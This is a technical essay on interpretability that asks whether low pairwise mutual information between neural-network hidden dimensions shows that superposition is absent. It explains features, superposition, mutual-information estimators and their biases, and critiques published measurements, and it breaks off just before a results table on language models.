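# Statistical independence of hidden-state dimensions, and what pairwise mutual information says about feature entanglement

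## Hidden states, features and superposition

A trained neural network turns each input into lists of numbers and computes its answer from those lists. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers stand for. This would be easiest if each number had its own meaning, because a researcher could then read the list item by item. Two numbers are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other, and measurements on language models show that many pairs of these numbers are close to independent. Whether this implies that the numbers have separate meanings depends on how networks represent the properties of an input. According to superposition, a widely held hypothesis, networks represent more properties than they have numbers.

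### Hidden states, dimensions and neurons

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network produces for one input at one layer. A language model has a hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Each position in the list is a dimension. For example, a tiny model with three-dimensional hidden states might have the hidden state (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) for the token "river" at some layer.

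In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this vector passes from layer to layer along the "residual stream". Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Part of that computation is done by neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to that one sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

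Let one neuron have the input weights (1, 1, 0). Its sum is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, which the ReLU leaves alone, and the neuron adds 1.0 times its output weights, say (0.5, 0, −1.5), to the stream. A second neuron, with input weights (0, 1, 1), arrives at −0.5. The ReLU turns this into zero and the neuron adds nothing. The hidden state leaves the layer as (2.5, −1.0, −1.0). (Real transformer layers also move information between tokens and rescale the vector, which the example ignores.)

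The values of a layer's neurons also form a hidden state, in which each dimension is a neuron. The coordinates of the residual stream are dimensions but not neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. Real models are much wider than the example. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) studied 2,560 residual-stream dimensions and 9,216 neurons in a single layer of Qwen 3.5-4B, an open language model from Alibaba.

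### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names an animal". The usual model treats a feature as an amount along a direction in the hidden space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) motivates this model with a well-known result on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", so gender behaves like a direction in that space.

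Suppose a layer has m dimensions and represents n features. Write f for the list of feature amounts on a given input, and let W be a grid of numbers with m rows and n columns, in which column i, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The hidden state is then

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

Only the last step, from feature amounts to hidden state, is linear, and the amounts can be complicated functions of the input. The model is also an idealisation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to representations of days and months that lie on circles, which no single direction captures.

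The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction. Suppose features 1 and 2 have directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an input contains feature 1 in the amount 2 and none of feature 2. The hidden state is then (2, 0). Its dot product with w₁ is 2, the correct amount, but its dot product with w₂ is 1.2, even though feature 2 is absent. This false reading is called interference, and it occurs because the two directions are not perpendicular.

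With two features in two dimensions, W has an inverse, so a better linear readout can remove the error completely. When there are more features than dimensions (n > m), W has no inverse, and no linear readout can recover every possible combination of feature amounts.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Only m directions in m dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with m. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a classical result that limits how small the overlaps between directions can be. Among n directions of unit length in m dimensions, the largest absolute dot product is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 25,600 features in 2,560 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.019. The bound leaves room for ten features per dimension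 with very small overlaps, but it does not prove that such an arrangement exists, and a trained network need not come near it.

Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active together, so the existence of enough directions does not show that a network can use them. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a toy autoencoder, a small network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is the feature list itself, so the experimenters know exactly what the features are. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The middle layer computes h = Wf, with fewer dimensions than there are features. The output is

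f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where Wᵀh reads the hidden state along each feature's direction, b is a list of learned offsets, and the ReLU cuts off whatever is negative. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on the features that the experimenters designate as important.

With five features and two middle dimensions, sparsity determines how many features the network represents and how it arranges them. When every feature is active on every input, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. A comparison network without the ReLU represents only the two most important features at every sparsity level.

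Sparsity matters because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the hidden state is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ without error unless both features are present, in which case they cancel, h is zero, and both readings are wrong.

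That happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². A network that used the whole dimension for feature 1 and always predicted feature 2 to be absent would have an expected error of p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller (0.0002 against 0.01). This advantage requires the nonlinear readout, because the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

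The same reasoning applies to the larger toy models. If one feature is active and another feature's direction points partly away from it, the false reading is negative and the ReLU removes it. The network can also remove a small positive false reading by learning a negative offset, though that offset shrinks the true readings too. In a pentagon with directions of unit length, neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 and the rest by −0.81, so only the neighbours give positive false readings when a single feature is active. Inputs with several active features remain difficult, but two or more of the five are active on only about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, compared with 81% at 50% sparsity.

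I would not read these experiments as a measurement of language models, and neither did the people who ran them:

Toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear, but Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition of superposition than one based only on the number of features. They define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error. The second condition excludes directions that can be defined but whose feature values cannot be recovered.

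### Superposition and polysemanticity

Researchers began to take superposition seriously largely because of polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* illustrates the scale: when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of their neuron's variance. Superposition would account for polysemanticity because, when a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

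Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose two features each align with one of two neurons, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, there are no more features than dimensions, and reversing the rotation restores the original arrangement.

Training can also mix features by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. In that work, random starting weights still assign several features to the same neuron, and regularisation or noise keeps them there. In other cases the task calls for mixing. A small network can compute xy from the difference between approximations of (x + y)² and (x − y)², and each of its neurons then depends on both inputs. The essay gives no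 confirmed case of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of those neurons must be polysemantic. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, as in word vectors or the residual stream. The term "polysemantic neuron" doesn't apply there, but the individual dimensions of such a vector still mix features.

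### Three things called entanglement

Entanglement, in the general sense, means that reading or changing one feature also picks up or changes others. The word covers three different situations, and simple examples show that they don't always occur together.

Features can share dimensions, as in the 45-degree rotation, where both features have nonzero entries in both dimensions. A single dimension therefore contains a mixture of the two, but projecting the hidden state onto one feature's direction recovers that feature alone. Sharing depends on the choice of axes, so a rotation can create or remove it.

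Feature directions can overlap, meaning that their dot product is nonzero. When they do, even reading along a feature's own direction picks up the other feature, and rotation can't fix this because it leaves dot products unchanged. Overlapping directions always share at least one dimension, since their dot product can be nonzero only if both have a nonzero entry in the same dimension. Directions can also share dimensions without overlapping, as the rotated pair does.

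Features can also occur together in the data. French text tends to contain accented letters, so a feature for French and a feature for accents will often be active on the same inputs. This is statistical dependence between the amounts in f, and it does not determine W. The network could give each feature its own perpendicular dimension, and the two amounts would still rise and fall together. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes the related point, in a more formal setting, that factors that depend on one another can still have separate representations with no loss of information.

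Co-occurrence influences which directions a network learns. According to Shi and colleagues, features that rarely appear together can take opposite directions with little harm, as in the one-dimensional example. Features that often appear together may need to be separated, or they may take partly aligned directions and help reconstruct each other. The outcome depends on the training objective as well as the correlation.

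### The inference under test

If networks do use superposition, reading their features takes work. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to decompose hidden states into a much larger set of directions. Researchers wouldn't need to train one if they could read each dimension by itself, and a four-step argument from statistical independence seems to show that they can.

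1. Superposition makes features share dimensions. With more features than dimensions, a separate dimension for each is impossible. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in just these terms, as many features sharing the same representational dimensions.
2. Shared features make dimensions dependent. If a feature's direction has nonzero entries in dimensions 7 and 12, both values shift whenever the feature is active. Seeing one of them should therefore help in guessing the other.
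3. Dimensions are almost independent when researchers measure them. Nalagatla estimated the pairwise mutual information between the signs of dimensions (how many bits, on average, the sign of one gives about the sign of another) and found values close to zero in several language models.
4. So there is little superposition in these models, and a researcher can read their dimensions singly.

Nalagatla finds stronger dependence between dimensions in narrow toy autoencoders than in language models, and takes this as a sign that real transformers are not under the pressure that forces features together in the toys. But Nalagatla states explicitly that the paper does not refute superposition. It argues for functional independence, which means that adding up the votes of single dimensions is enough to read a feature and that combining dimensions nonlinearly brings no practical gain. This claim concerns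 what is needed to read the hidden state, and Nalagatla distinguishes it from strict statistical independence.

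## What pairwise mutual information measures

Step 3 of the argument from independence is that pairs of dimensions share almost no information. How much this establishes depends on which inputs the researchers averaged over, how much precision they kept in each dimension's value, and whether their sample was large enough to distinguish a small amount of shared information from none.

### Independent over what?

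A trained network always produces the same hidden state for the same input, so the only randomness in its hidden states comes from the choice of input. Whether dimensions 7 and 12 are independent therefore depends on the collection of inputs as well as the network.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, measure sign mutual information over two collections of tokens. The first contains vocabulary tokens, each given to the network alone after the marker that opens every sequence. Each token counts equally, so an obscure fragment of computer code has the same weight as "the". The second contains tokens in running text (200 texts with 128 positions each), where common words recur and the surrounding words change the hidden state.

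Even a dimension's typical value differs between the two collections. For Gemma 3-4B, an open model from Google, the researchers compared signs taken relative to the vocabulary average with those taken relative to the average over running text. The signs differed on 48.5% of dimensions.

Mixing different kinds of text can create dependence. Suppose that half of the tokens come from prose and half from computer code, and that two dimensions are each positive on 10% of prose tokens and 90% of code tokens, with independent signs within each kind of text. In the mixture, the signs agree 82% of the time because both depend on the kind of text, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits. Mixing can also hide dependence. If two signs are each positive half the time in both kinds of text, but always agree in code and always disagree in prose, they are independent in the same mixture.

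Independence over random weights does not imply independence over inputs. Suppose a network has a single input x and two dimensions, h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = w₂x, with the two weights drawn independently. If x is fixed at 2, h₁ and h₂ are independent over the random weights. But if the weights are fixed at 0.5 and −1.5 and x varies, h₂ is always −3 times h₁, so either value determines the other. A theorem about random weights can therefore be true even though the dimensions of every individual network are completely dependent.

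Nalagatla and colleagues run a control on untrained networks, but it uses one random seed and tests whether recognisable features appear, so it gives no evidence about independence over random weights. Interpretability researchers want to understand one trained network, so the relevant randomness is the choice of input to that network.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

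H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A sign that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is positive 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if it is always positive, the entropy is zero. The entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p is usually written H₂(p).

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning the other:

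I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

The fraction in the second form compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur under independence. If the two are equal for every combination, every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. The converse also holds, as Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, notes: mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent. (Many papers use natural logarithms and give their results in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

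For signs, the whole calculation fits in a table with four cells. Suppose 1,000 tokens give these counts:

| | Dimension 12 positive | Dimension 12 negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimension 7 positive | 300 | 200 |
| Dimension 7 negative | 200 | 300 |

Each sign is positive on half the tokens, so independence would put 250 tokens in each cell. The cells where the signs agree hold 1.2 times that number, and log₂ 1.2 is 0.263. The cells where they disagree hold 0.8 times that number, and log₂ 0.8 is −0.322. Weighting these logarithms by frequency gives a mutual information of 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 = 0.029 bits.

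Knowing the sign of dimension 7 raises the chance of guessing the sign of dimension 12 correctly from 50% to 60%, which amounts to only 0.03 bits of information. For small advantages, the information grows with the square of the advantage, so a 55% success rate corresponds to about a quarter as much, 0.007 bits.

For continuous values, the definition uses densities and an integral instead of probabilities and a sum, but this version is hard to apply to deterministic networks. Suppose every token in a vocabulary produces a slightly different value in dimension 7. That value identifies the token, and the token determines the exact value of dimension 12. If the same holds for every dimension, then over the roughly 248,000 isolated tokens of Qwen 3.5-4B, each pair of dimensions has a mutual information of log₂ 248,000, or 17.9 bits, whatever the network has learned.

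Hu and Príncipe (2026) report a related problem in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*. Their estimate of the dependence between an autoencoder's input and its noise-free features grew without bound during training. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the features made the dependence finite, but they then had to choose the amount of noise. Reducing values to signs or bins avoids the problem by discarding fine detail. Other estimators assume that the values come from a smooth density. Any estimate of the mutual information between two dimensions therefore depends on a decision about how finely to look at their values.

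### Uncorrelated but dependent

Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a linear relationship. Zero correlation and zero sign mutual information are both much weaker conditions than independence.

Suppose two dimensions have the same magnitude, either 1 or 10 with equal probability, but their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The hidden state can be (10, −10) or (−1, −1), but never (10, 1). At either magnitude, the product of the two values is positive as often as it is negative, so the correlation is zero. Each of the four sign combinations occurs for a quarter of the inputs, so the sign mutual information is also zero.

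The dimensions are nevertheless dependent, because a 10 in the first rules out 1 and −1 in the second. Each dimension has four equally likely values (−10, −1, 1 and 10), so its entropy is 2 bits. The pair has eight equally likely combinations, so its entropy is 3 bits. The mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit.

This kind of dependence arises whenever something makes the whole hidden state larger on some inputs than on others. Rescaling every vector to the same length would remove it in the example, but dimensions can also share information about magnitude in ways that no common rescaling removes.

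A dimension's sign is computed from its value, so two signs can't share more information than the two full values do. If the mutual information between the signs is clearly positive, the dimensions must therefore be dependent, but if it is zero, we know only that the signs are independent. Nalagatla and colleagues interpret signs as carrying the content of a hidden state and magnitudes as carrying its strength. On that interpretation, two dimensions could be strong on exactly the same inputs without affecting the mutual information between their signs.

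Even the full mutual information covers only two dimensions at a time, and the dimensions can be independent in every pair without being jointly independent.

### From bits to correlations

Thousandths of a bit are hard to interpret. They become easier to judge after conversion into correlations, which is possible if the two dimensions are jointly Gaussian. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, give the formula for a Gaussian pair with correlation r, which in bits is

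I = −½ log₂(1 − r²).

The corresponding formula for signs follows from a geometrical argument. Any two Gaussian quantities with zero mean and equal variance can be written as the projections of one random point in a plane onto two directions. The point is equally likely to lie at any angle, and the angle between the directions is arccos(r). The two projections have opposite signs only if the point falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. Together the wedges take up a fraction arccos(r)/π of the full circle, so the signs agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Since each sign alone is a fair coin,

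I(signs) = 1 − H₂(1/2 + arcsin(r)/π).

For small r, the first formula is close to 0.72r² and the second to 0.29r². The signs of a weakly correlated Gaussian pair therefore share about 40% as much information as the values themselves (the ratio approaches 4/π² as r approaches 0). The table applies both formulas to three values of sign mutual information.

| Sign mutual information (bits) | Signs agree | Correlation r | Mutual information of full values (bits) |
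| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 51.9% | 0.06 | 0.0025 |
| 0.006 | 54.6% | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| 0.073 | 65.8% | 0.48 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.06 is slight. But the 0.073 bits in the last row, the largest value that Nalagatla and colleagues report for a pair of language-model dimensions, corresponds to a correlation that many fields would call substantial. One dimension would account for 23% of the other's variance.

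The table holds only for Gaussian pairs whose signs are taken relative to their mean. The dimensions with a shared magnitude have a sign mutual information of zero and a full mutual information of 1 bit, a combination that appears in no row of the table.

### Estimating it from samples

Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they have to estimate mutual information from a finite set of hidden states. Estimation methods differ mainly in how much detail they keep and in how they fail.

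The simplest method uses a sign table. The researcher counts the four combinations of signs, divides each count by the number of tokens and puts the frequencies into the formula, as in the example with 1,000 tokens. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. A sign table needs little data but ignores magnitude.

Binning keeps some of the magnitude. The researcher divides each dimension's range into intervals, counts how many tokens fall into each combination of intervals and again uses the plug-in formula. Intervals with equal numbers of tokens work better than intervals of equal width, since outliers would leave most equal-width intervals nearly empty. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (Karwa and Singh, 2025) uses ten such bins for each dimension of sentence vectors from BERT and two other models. It measures the information between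 a dimension and a label for which of two contrasting sentences the vector came from, rather than between two dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

More bins keep more detail but leave fewer tokens in each cell. With 25,600 tokens and two independent dimensions, ten bins per dimension give 100 cells with about 256 tokens each, while a hundred bins per dimension give 10,000 cells with fewer than three tokens each. Kraskov and colleagues point out that the binned estimate approaches the true value if the sample size goes to infinity first and the bin size then goes to zero, which is impossible with a finite dataset.

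Their own method does without bins and adapts to the local density of the data. For each of N points in the plane of the two dimensions, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the k-th nearest neighbour, taking as the distance whichever is larger, the horizontal or the vertical difference. This defines a square around the point that just reaches the neighbour.
2. Count the other points whose horizontal difference is smaller than that distance, ignoring the vertical. Call this number n_x.
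3. Do the same for the vertical difference, which gives n_y.
4. Average over all points and compute I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩ nats, where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The method compares the number of points in the square with the number expected under independence. Suppose N is 1,000 and k is 3. If the vertical and horizontal strips through a point each contain about 50 others, independence predicts about three points in the square, so the point contributes almost nothing. If each strip contains only 20, the square holds far more points than independence predicts, and the point contributes about 2.6 bits.

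Kraskov and colleagues found, in tests on several distributions, that their mutual information estimate averaged zero, within statistical error, whenever the variables were independent. They conjecture that this holds exactly but have no proof. This makes the estimator attractive for work on hidden states, where the true values may be close to zero.

Neural estimators replace counting with a trained network. The researcher takes real pairs (x, y) and makes false pairs by matching each x with a y from a different input. A small network called the critic then learns to give real pairs a higher score T than false ones. The Donsker–Varadhan formula turns the scores into a lower bound on the mutual information, in nats:

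I ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_false[exp(T)].

A critic that can't distinguish real pairs from false ones gives every pair the same score, which makes the bound zero. A result near zero can therefore mean either that the variables are independent or that the critic learned badly. The best-known estimator of this type is MINE. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains that MINE's estimates vary a lot and are no longer a strict lower bound when the second term is approximated from samples. Estimates from InfoNCE, a popular alternative, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128.

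In *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech*, Kashyap, Schuller and Pathirana (2026) show how much the methods' estimates can differ on the same data. They compared groups of 16 to 33 handcrafted speech measurements related to emotion, language and illness, using 500 samples per dataset. For the three pairs of groups, MINE averaged 0.00 nats, CLUB, a neural method meant to give an upper bound, averaged between 0.07 and 0.14 nats, and the nearest-neighbour method averaged between 0.21 and 0.26 nats.

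Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the groups are nearly independent. But for every pair, the nearest-neighbour estimate exceeds the supposed upper bound by 0.11 to 0.19 nats, so at least one of the two methods must be wrong. This gap is about as large as, or larger than, the dependence they report, which is 0.10 to 0.12 nats from a weighted combination of all three methods.

Mutual information is much easier to estimate between two single dimensions than between two groups of measurements. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods perform well on low-dimensional data, and neural estimators add little there. For a pair of dimensions, it is sensible to combine a sign table with a binned or nearest-neighbour estimate, which can detect a relationship between magnitudes that the sign table misses.

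### Why estimates come out too high

Plug-in estimates are too high on average. With two independent fair signs, we expect 25 of 100 tokens in each cell, but an actual sample might have 28, 23, 22 and 27, and the formula treats that imbalance as dependence. The true value is zero and the estimate can never be negative, so the errors don't cancel over many samples. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) warns that this can make independent variables appear correlated.

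Bâ derives the size of the error from the entropies. With N independent samples and c cells, the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low by about (c − 1)/(2N) nats, because a finite sample looks less varied than its source. For a table with a rows and b columns, the joint entropy has ab cells and the separate entropies have a and b. Mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint one, so its error is proportional to (ab − 1) − (a − 1) − (b − 1), which equals (a − 1)(b − 1). In bits, the plug-in estimate is too high by about

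(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2).

With 25,600 independent tokens, the average estimate for two independent dimensions is 0.00003 bits if each is reduced to its sign and 0.0023 bits if each is divided into ten bins. An estimate of 0.002 bits would therefore be clear evidence of dependence between signs, but no evidence of dependence between ten-bin variables.

Bâ checked the formula by simulating 2,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes, using two independent variables that were equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average estimate was 5% above the predicted bias with 50 observations and matched it to two decimal places with 500. The bias matters most when the true dependence is weak. In Bâ's main example, motor insurance, the mutual information between drivers' age and the severity of their claims is 0.0097 nats, and the bias with 100 policyholders is about three times as large.

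Individual pairs scatter around this average. If two signs are independent, 2N ln 2 times the estimate follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. With 25,600 independent tokens, 5% of independent pairs would have estimates above 0.0001 bits, and about 0.1% would have estimates above 0.0003 bits.

These figures assume independent samples, and tokens from the same text are not independent. A dimension that responds to the topic may keep one sign through a whole document, in which case the 128 tokens of that document are worth little more than one observation. Bâ leaves dependent data to future work. The formula can still indicate the range, if N stands for the effective number of independent observations:

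| Effective N for 200 texts of 128 tokens | Bias, signs (bits) | Bias, ten bins a side (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,600 (every token independent) | 0.00003 | 0.0023 |
| 2,000 (ten observations per text) | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| 200 (one observation per text) | 0.0036 | 0.29 |

The averages published for running text, about 0.001 bits, are far above the bias in the first row and well below the bias in the last. Without an estimate of the effective sample size, it is hard to tell how much of such an average reflects real dependence. The bias makes the dimensions look more dependent than they are, so it cannot explain why the published values are low.

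Subtracting the predicted bias helps as long as there are few cells relative to the sample. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports that the correction then averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. With many cells relative to the sample, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative. The 0.29 bits in the last row of the table is suspect for the same reason, since it comes from 100 cells and only 200 effective observations.

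Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller parts of the data to see whether it changes, which doesn't rely on the formula. For language models, the parts should consist of whole texts. Suppose all 200 texts give 0.0009 bits and random halves give 0.0012 on average. Halving the number of texts doubles the bias, so the difference of about 0.0003 bits is the bias in the full sample, and the corrected estimate is 0.0006. This method doesn't require knowing how many independent observations a text contains.

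### Shuffling, rotation and division by entropy

A small estimate of mutual information can only be interpreted against a baseline. Nalagatla and colleagues' table of sign mutual information has no shuffled, rotated or entropy-adjusted baseline, and each would address a different doubt.

Shuffling shows what the estimator returns when there is no dependence. The researcher keeps the values of dimension 7 in place, randomly reassigns the values of dimension 12 to other tokens, and estimates the mutual information again. This preserves each dimension's distribution but removes any dependence between them. Repeating this many times gives the range of estimates to expect from independent dimensions.

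With running text, shuffling individual tokens is too generous a test. It breaks up the long runs of similar values within each document, so the shuffled data behave like 25,600 independent observations when the real data do not. A better version matches dimension 7 in one text with dimension 12 in another text, position by position. The runs survive, and the shuffled estimates then include the larger bias that comes with them. (Any dependence that comes purely from a token's position in the text also survives, so this version can hide it.)

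Rotating the hidden state tests whether the network's own dimensions are special. Rescaling a single dimension leaves its mutual information with every other dimension unchanged, but a rotation mixes dimensions and can change it greatly. For instance, two independent Gaussian dimensions with variances 9 and 1 have a correlation of 0.8 after a 45-degree rotation and share 0.74 bits.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random rotations usually produce much weaker dependence than this. Suppose a model's hidden states are Gaussian and vary equally along 100 perpendicular directions of a 2,560-dimensional space, and not at all along the others. Two perpendicular directions chosen at random then have a typical correlation of about 0.1, and the mutual information between their signs averages about 0.003 bits. An equally low average for the original dimensions would not be evidence for interpreting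 them one by one, because arbitrary directions would score just as low. To show that the original basis is special, this measure would have to differ between the original dimensions and random directions.

The mutual information between two signs can't exceed the entropy of either, so it is always low when one of the dimensions rarely changes sign. Dividing by entropy corrects for this. Suppose two dimensions are positive on 99.9% of tokens and negative on the same remaining 0.1%. Each sign determines the other completely, yet their mutual information is only 0.011 bits, which is the entropy of each sign. Two balanced signs with the same mutual information would agree on only 56% of tokens. Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies gives 1 for the first pair and 0.011 for the balanced pair.

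Another remedy is to take signs relative to each dimension's average instead of zero. Nalagatla and colleagues do this when they search for concepts without labels, because dimensions that are positive for most of the vocabulary would otherwise dominate the comparison between tokens. Using the median instead gives every sign close to its full bit of entropy, but the sign then records whether a value is above the median rather than whether it is positive. If the two lopsided dimensions vary independently except on the rare tokens where both turn negative, their signs relative to the median will agree on barely more than half of all tokens, and the average will barely reflect the one event that links them.

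## What has been measured in trained networks

Researchers have estimated the average dependence between pairs of dimensions in small image classifiers and in large language models, and found it to be low in both. The published numbers do not rule out a minority of strongly dependent pairs. Separate work on redundancy has found dimensions that can partly replace one another.

### Small image classifiers

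For *On the Weak Neural Dependence Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2018), Zhang, Jia and colleagues trained networks with five fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. They used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and varied the width of the layers from 5 to 1,000 neurons. On MNIST, the ReLU networks with more than 20 neurons per layer classified over 95% of the validation images correctly, so most of the measurements come from networks that had learned their task.

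The researchers passed 1,000 training images, 100 from each class, through each network and estimated the mutual information between neurons in the same layer from nearest-neighbour distances. Their estimator computes the entropy of each neuron and of the pair separately, so the errors may not cancel when the three results are combined. In a test where one variable had a far larger spread than the other, the estimates were much too low, so the researchers divided each neuron's values by their standard deviation. A few estimates on CIFAR-10 were still slightly negative.

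Zhang and colleagues ran the estimator 1,000 times on independent Gaussian samples of 1,000 points to see what it returns when there is no dependence. The result was 0.012 ± 0.042 nats, and they adopted 0.01 nats as a rough threshold for independence. As the layers became wider, the average over pairs fell to about this level in every layer except the last. They put the width needed for this at about 100 neurons in one passage and about 200 in another.

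The experiment shows that average dependence in wide layers is low, but it can't distinguish a small amount from zero. A Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.14 shares 0.01 nats. If that were the true average, the estimates would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.02, a difference too small to see on charts whose vertical axes run to 2 or 3 nats.

The exception for the last layer matters to the argument from independence because its neurons had the clearest meanings but were dependent, while the hidden neurons, which had no assigned meanings, were close to independent. The last layer has one neuron for each of the ten classes, and these are the only neurons in the network whose individual meanings we know in advance (one scores the digit 3, another the digit 7). The network converts their values into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues explain the dependence by competition between the classes,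 because when one becomes more likely, the others become less likely.

### The weak neural dependence lemma

Zhang and colleagues presented the experiments as support for a general result. According to their weak neural dependence lemma, the mutual information between any two neurons in the same layer, other than the last, approaches zero as the layer becomes infinitely wide. They intend this to hold at every stage of training, including before it starts. The proof runs as follows:

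1. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers. By the central limit theorem, the neurons of a wide layer are then independent Gaussians, with a mutual information of zero.
2. A single neuron matters little in a wide layer, so training hardly changes the distribution of its values, and its entropy H(X) stays constant. This is an assumption.
3. Training does not reduce H(X|Y), the entropy that remains in one neuron's value once another's is known.
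4. Mutual information equals H(X) − H(X|Y). If H(X) stays constant and H(X|Y) does not fall, the mutual information cannot rise above its initial value of zero.

Neurons start out independent for a single fixed input, when the weights are the only source of randomness, but they can be dependent once the input also varies. Suppose a layer of any width receives a single number x, equally likely to be 1 or 10, and each neuron multiplies it by its own weight from a standard Gaussian. Over random weights and inputs, a neuron's value exceeds 3 in magnitude 38% of the time. When one neuron's value is that large, x is almost certainly 10, so a second neuron's value exceeds 3 in magnitude 76% of the time.

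Within any one network the weights are fixed, so each neuron determines every other, however wide the layer.

Richer inputs weaken the dependence but don't necessarily remove it. If images followed a Gaussian distribution that varied equally along 50 perpendicular directions, two first-layer neurons with random weights would share about 0.01 nats of mutual information on average, at any width. The experiments could not have distinguished this from the zero that the lemma predicts.

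In the wide, fully connected networks, the average entropy of a neuron changed little during training, which gives some support to the assumption of constant entropy. But in a pilot test on a convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues found that the assumption did not seem to hold for the two final fully connected layers.

Even where each neuron's entropy stays constant during training, neurons can become dependent on each other. For example, training could make neuron 12 an exact copy of neuron 7 while each kept its initial distribution of values. Neither neuron's entropy would change, but either neuron's value would determine the other's.

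The lemma therefore depends on the claim that H(X|Y) does not fall. To defend this claim, Zhang and colleagues imagine resetting the weights that feed the two neurons to their initial distribution. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function (the universal approximation theorem), so they argue that later layers could compensate and the network would still compute the function it learned. But showing that another network could produce the same outputs does not establish anything about the hidden neurons of the trained network.

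This part of the proof also misuses the rule that conditioning reduces entropy. The rule describes the average effect of learning a random variable's value. Zhang and colleagues instead condition on two sets of weights having the same distribution, which is not the value of a random variable.

They acknowledge that the assumption and the theorem need more rigorous treatment. I find their experiments more informative than the proof, because the experiments estimate dependence across inputs in individual trained networks.

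### Signs in language models

Nalagatla and colleagues measured much less dependence in much larger networks. They used four open language models: Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B (2,560 dimensions each), Mistral 7B (4,096), and Qwen3-32B (5,120). In each model they chose 1,000 random pairs of dimensions and calculated the plug-in mutual information between the signs of the two dimensions, once over isolated vocabulary tokens and once over 25,600 tokens of running text. The table gives the results in bits.

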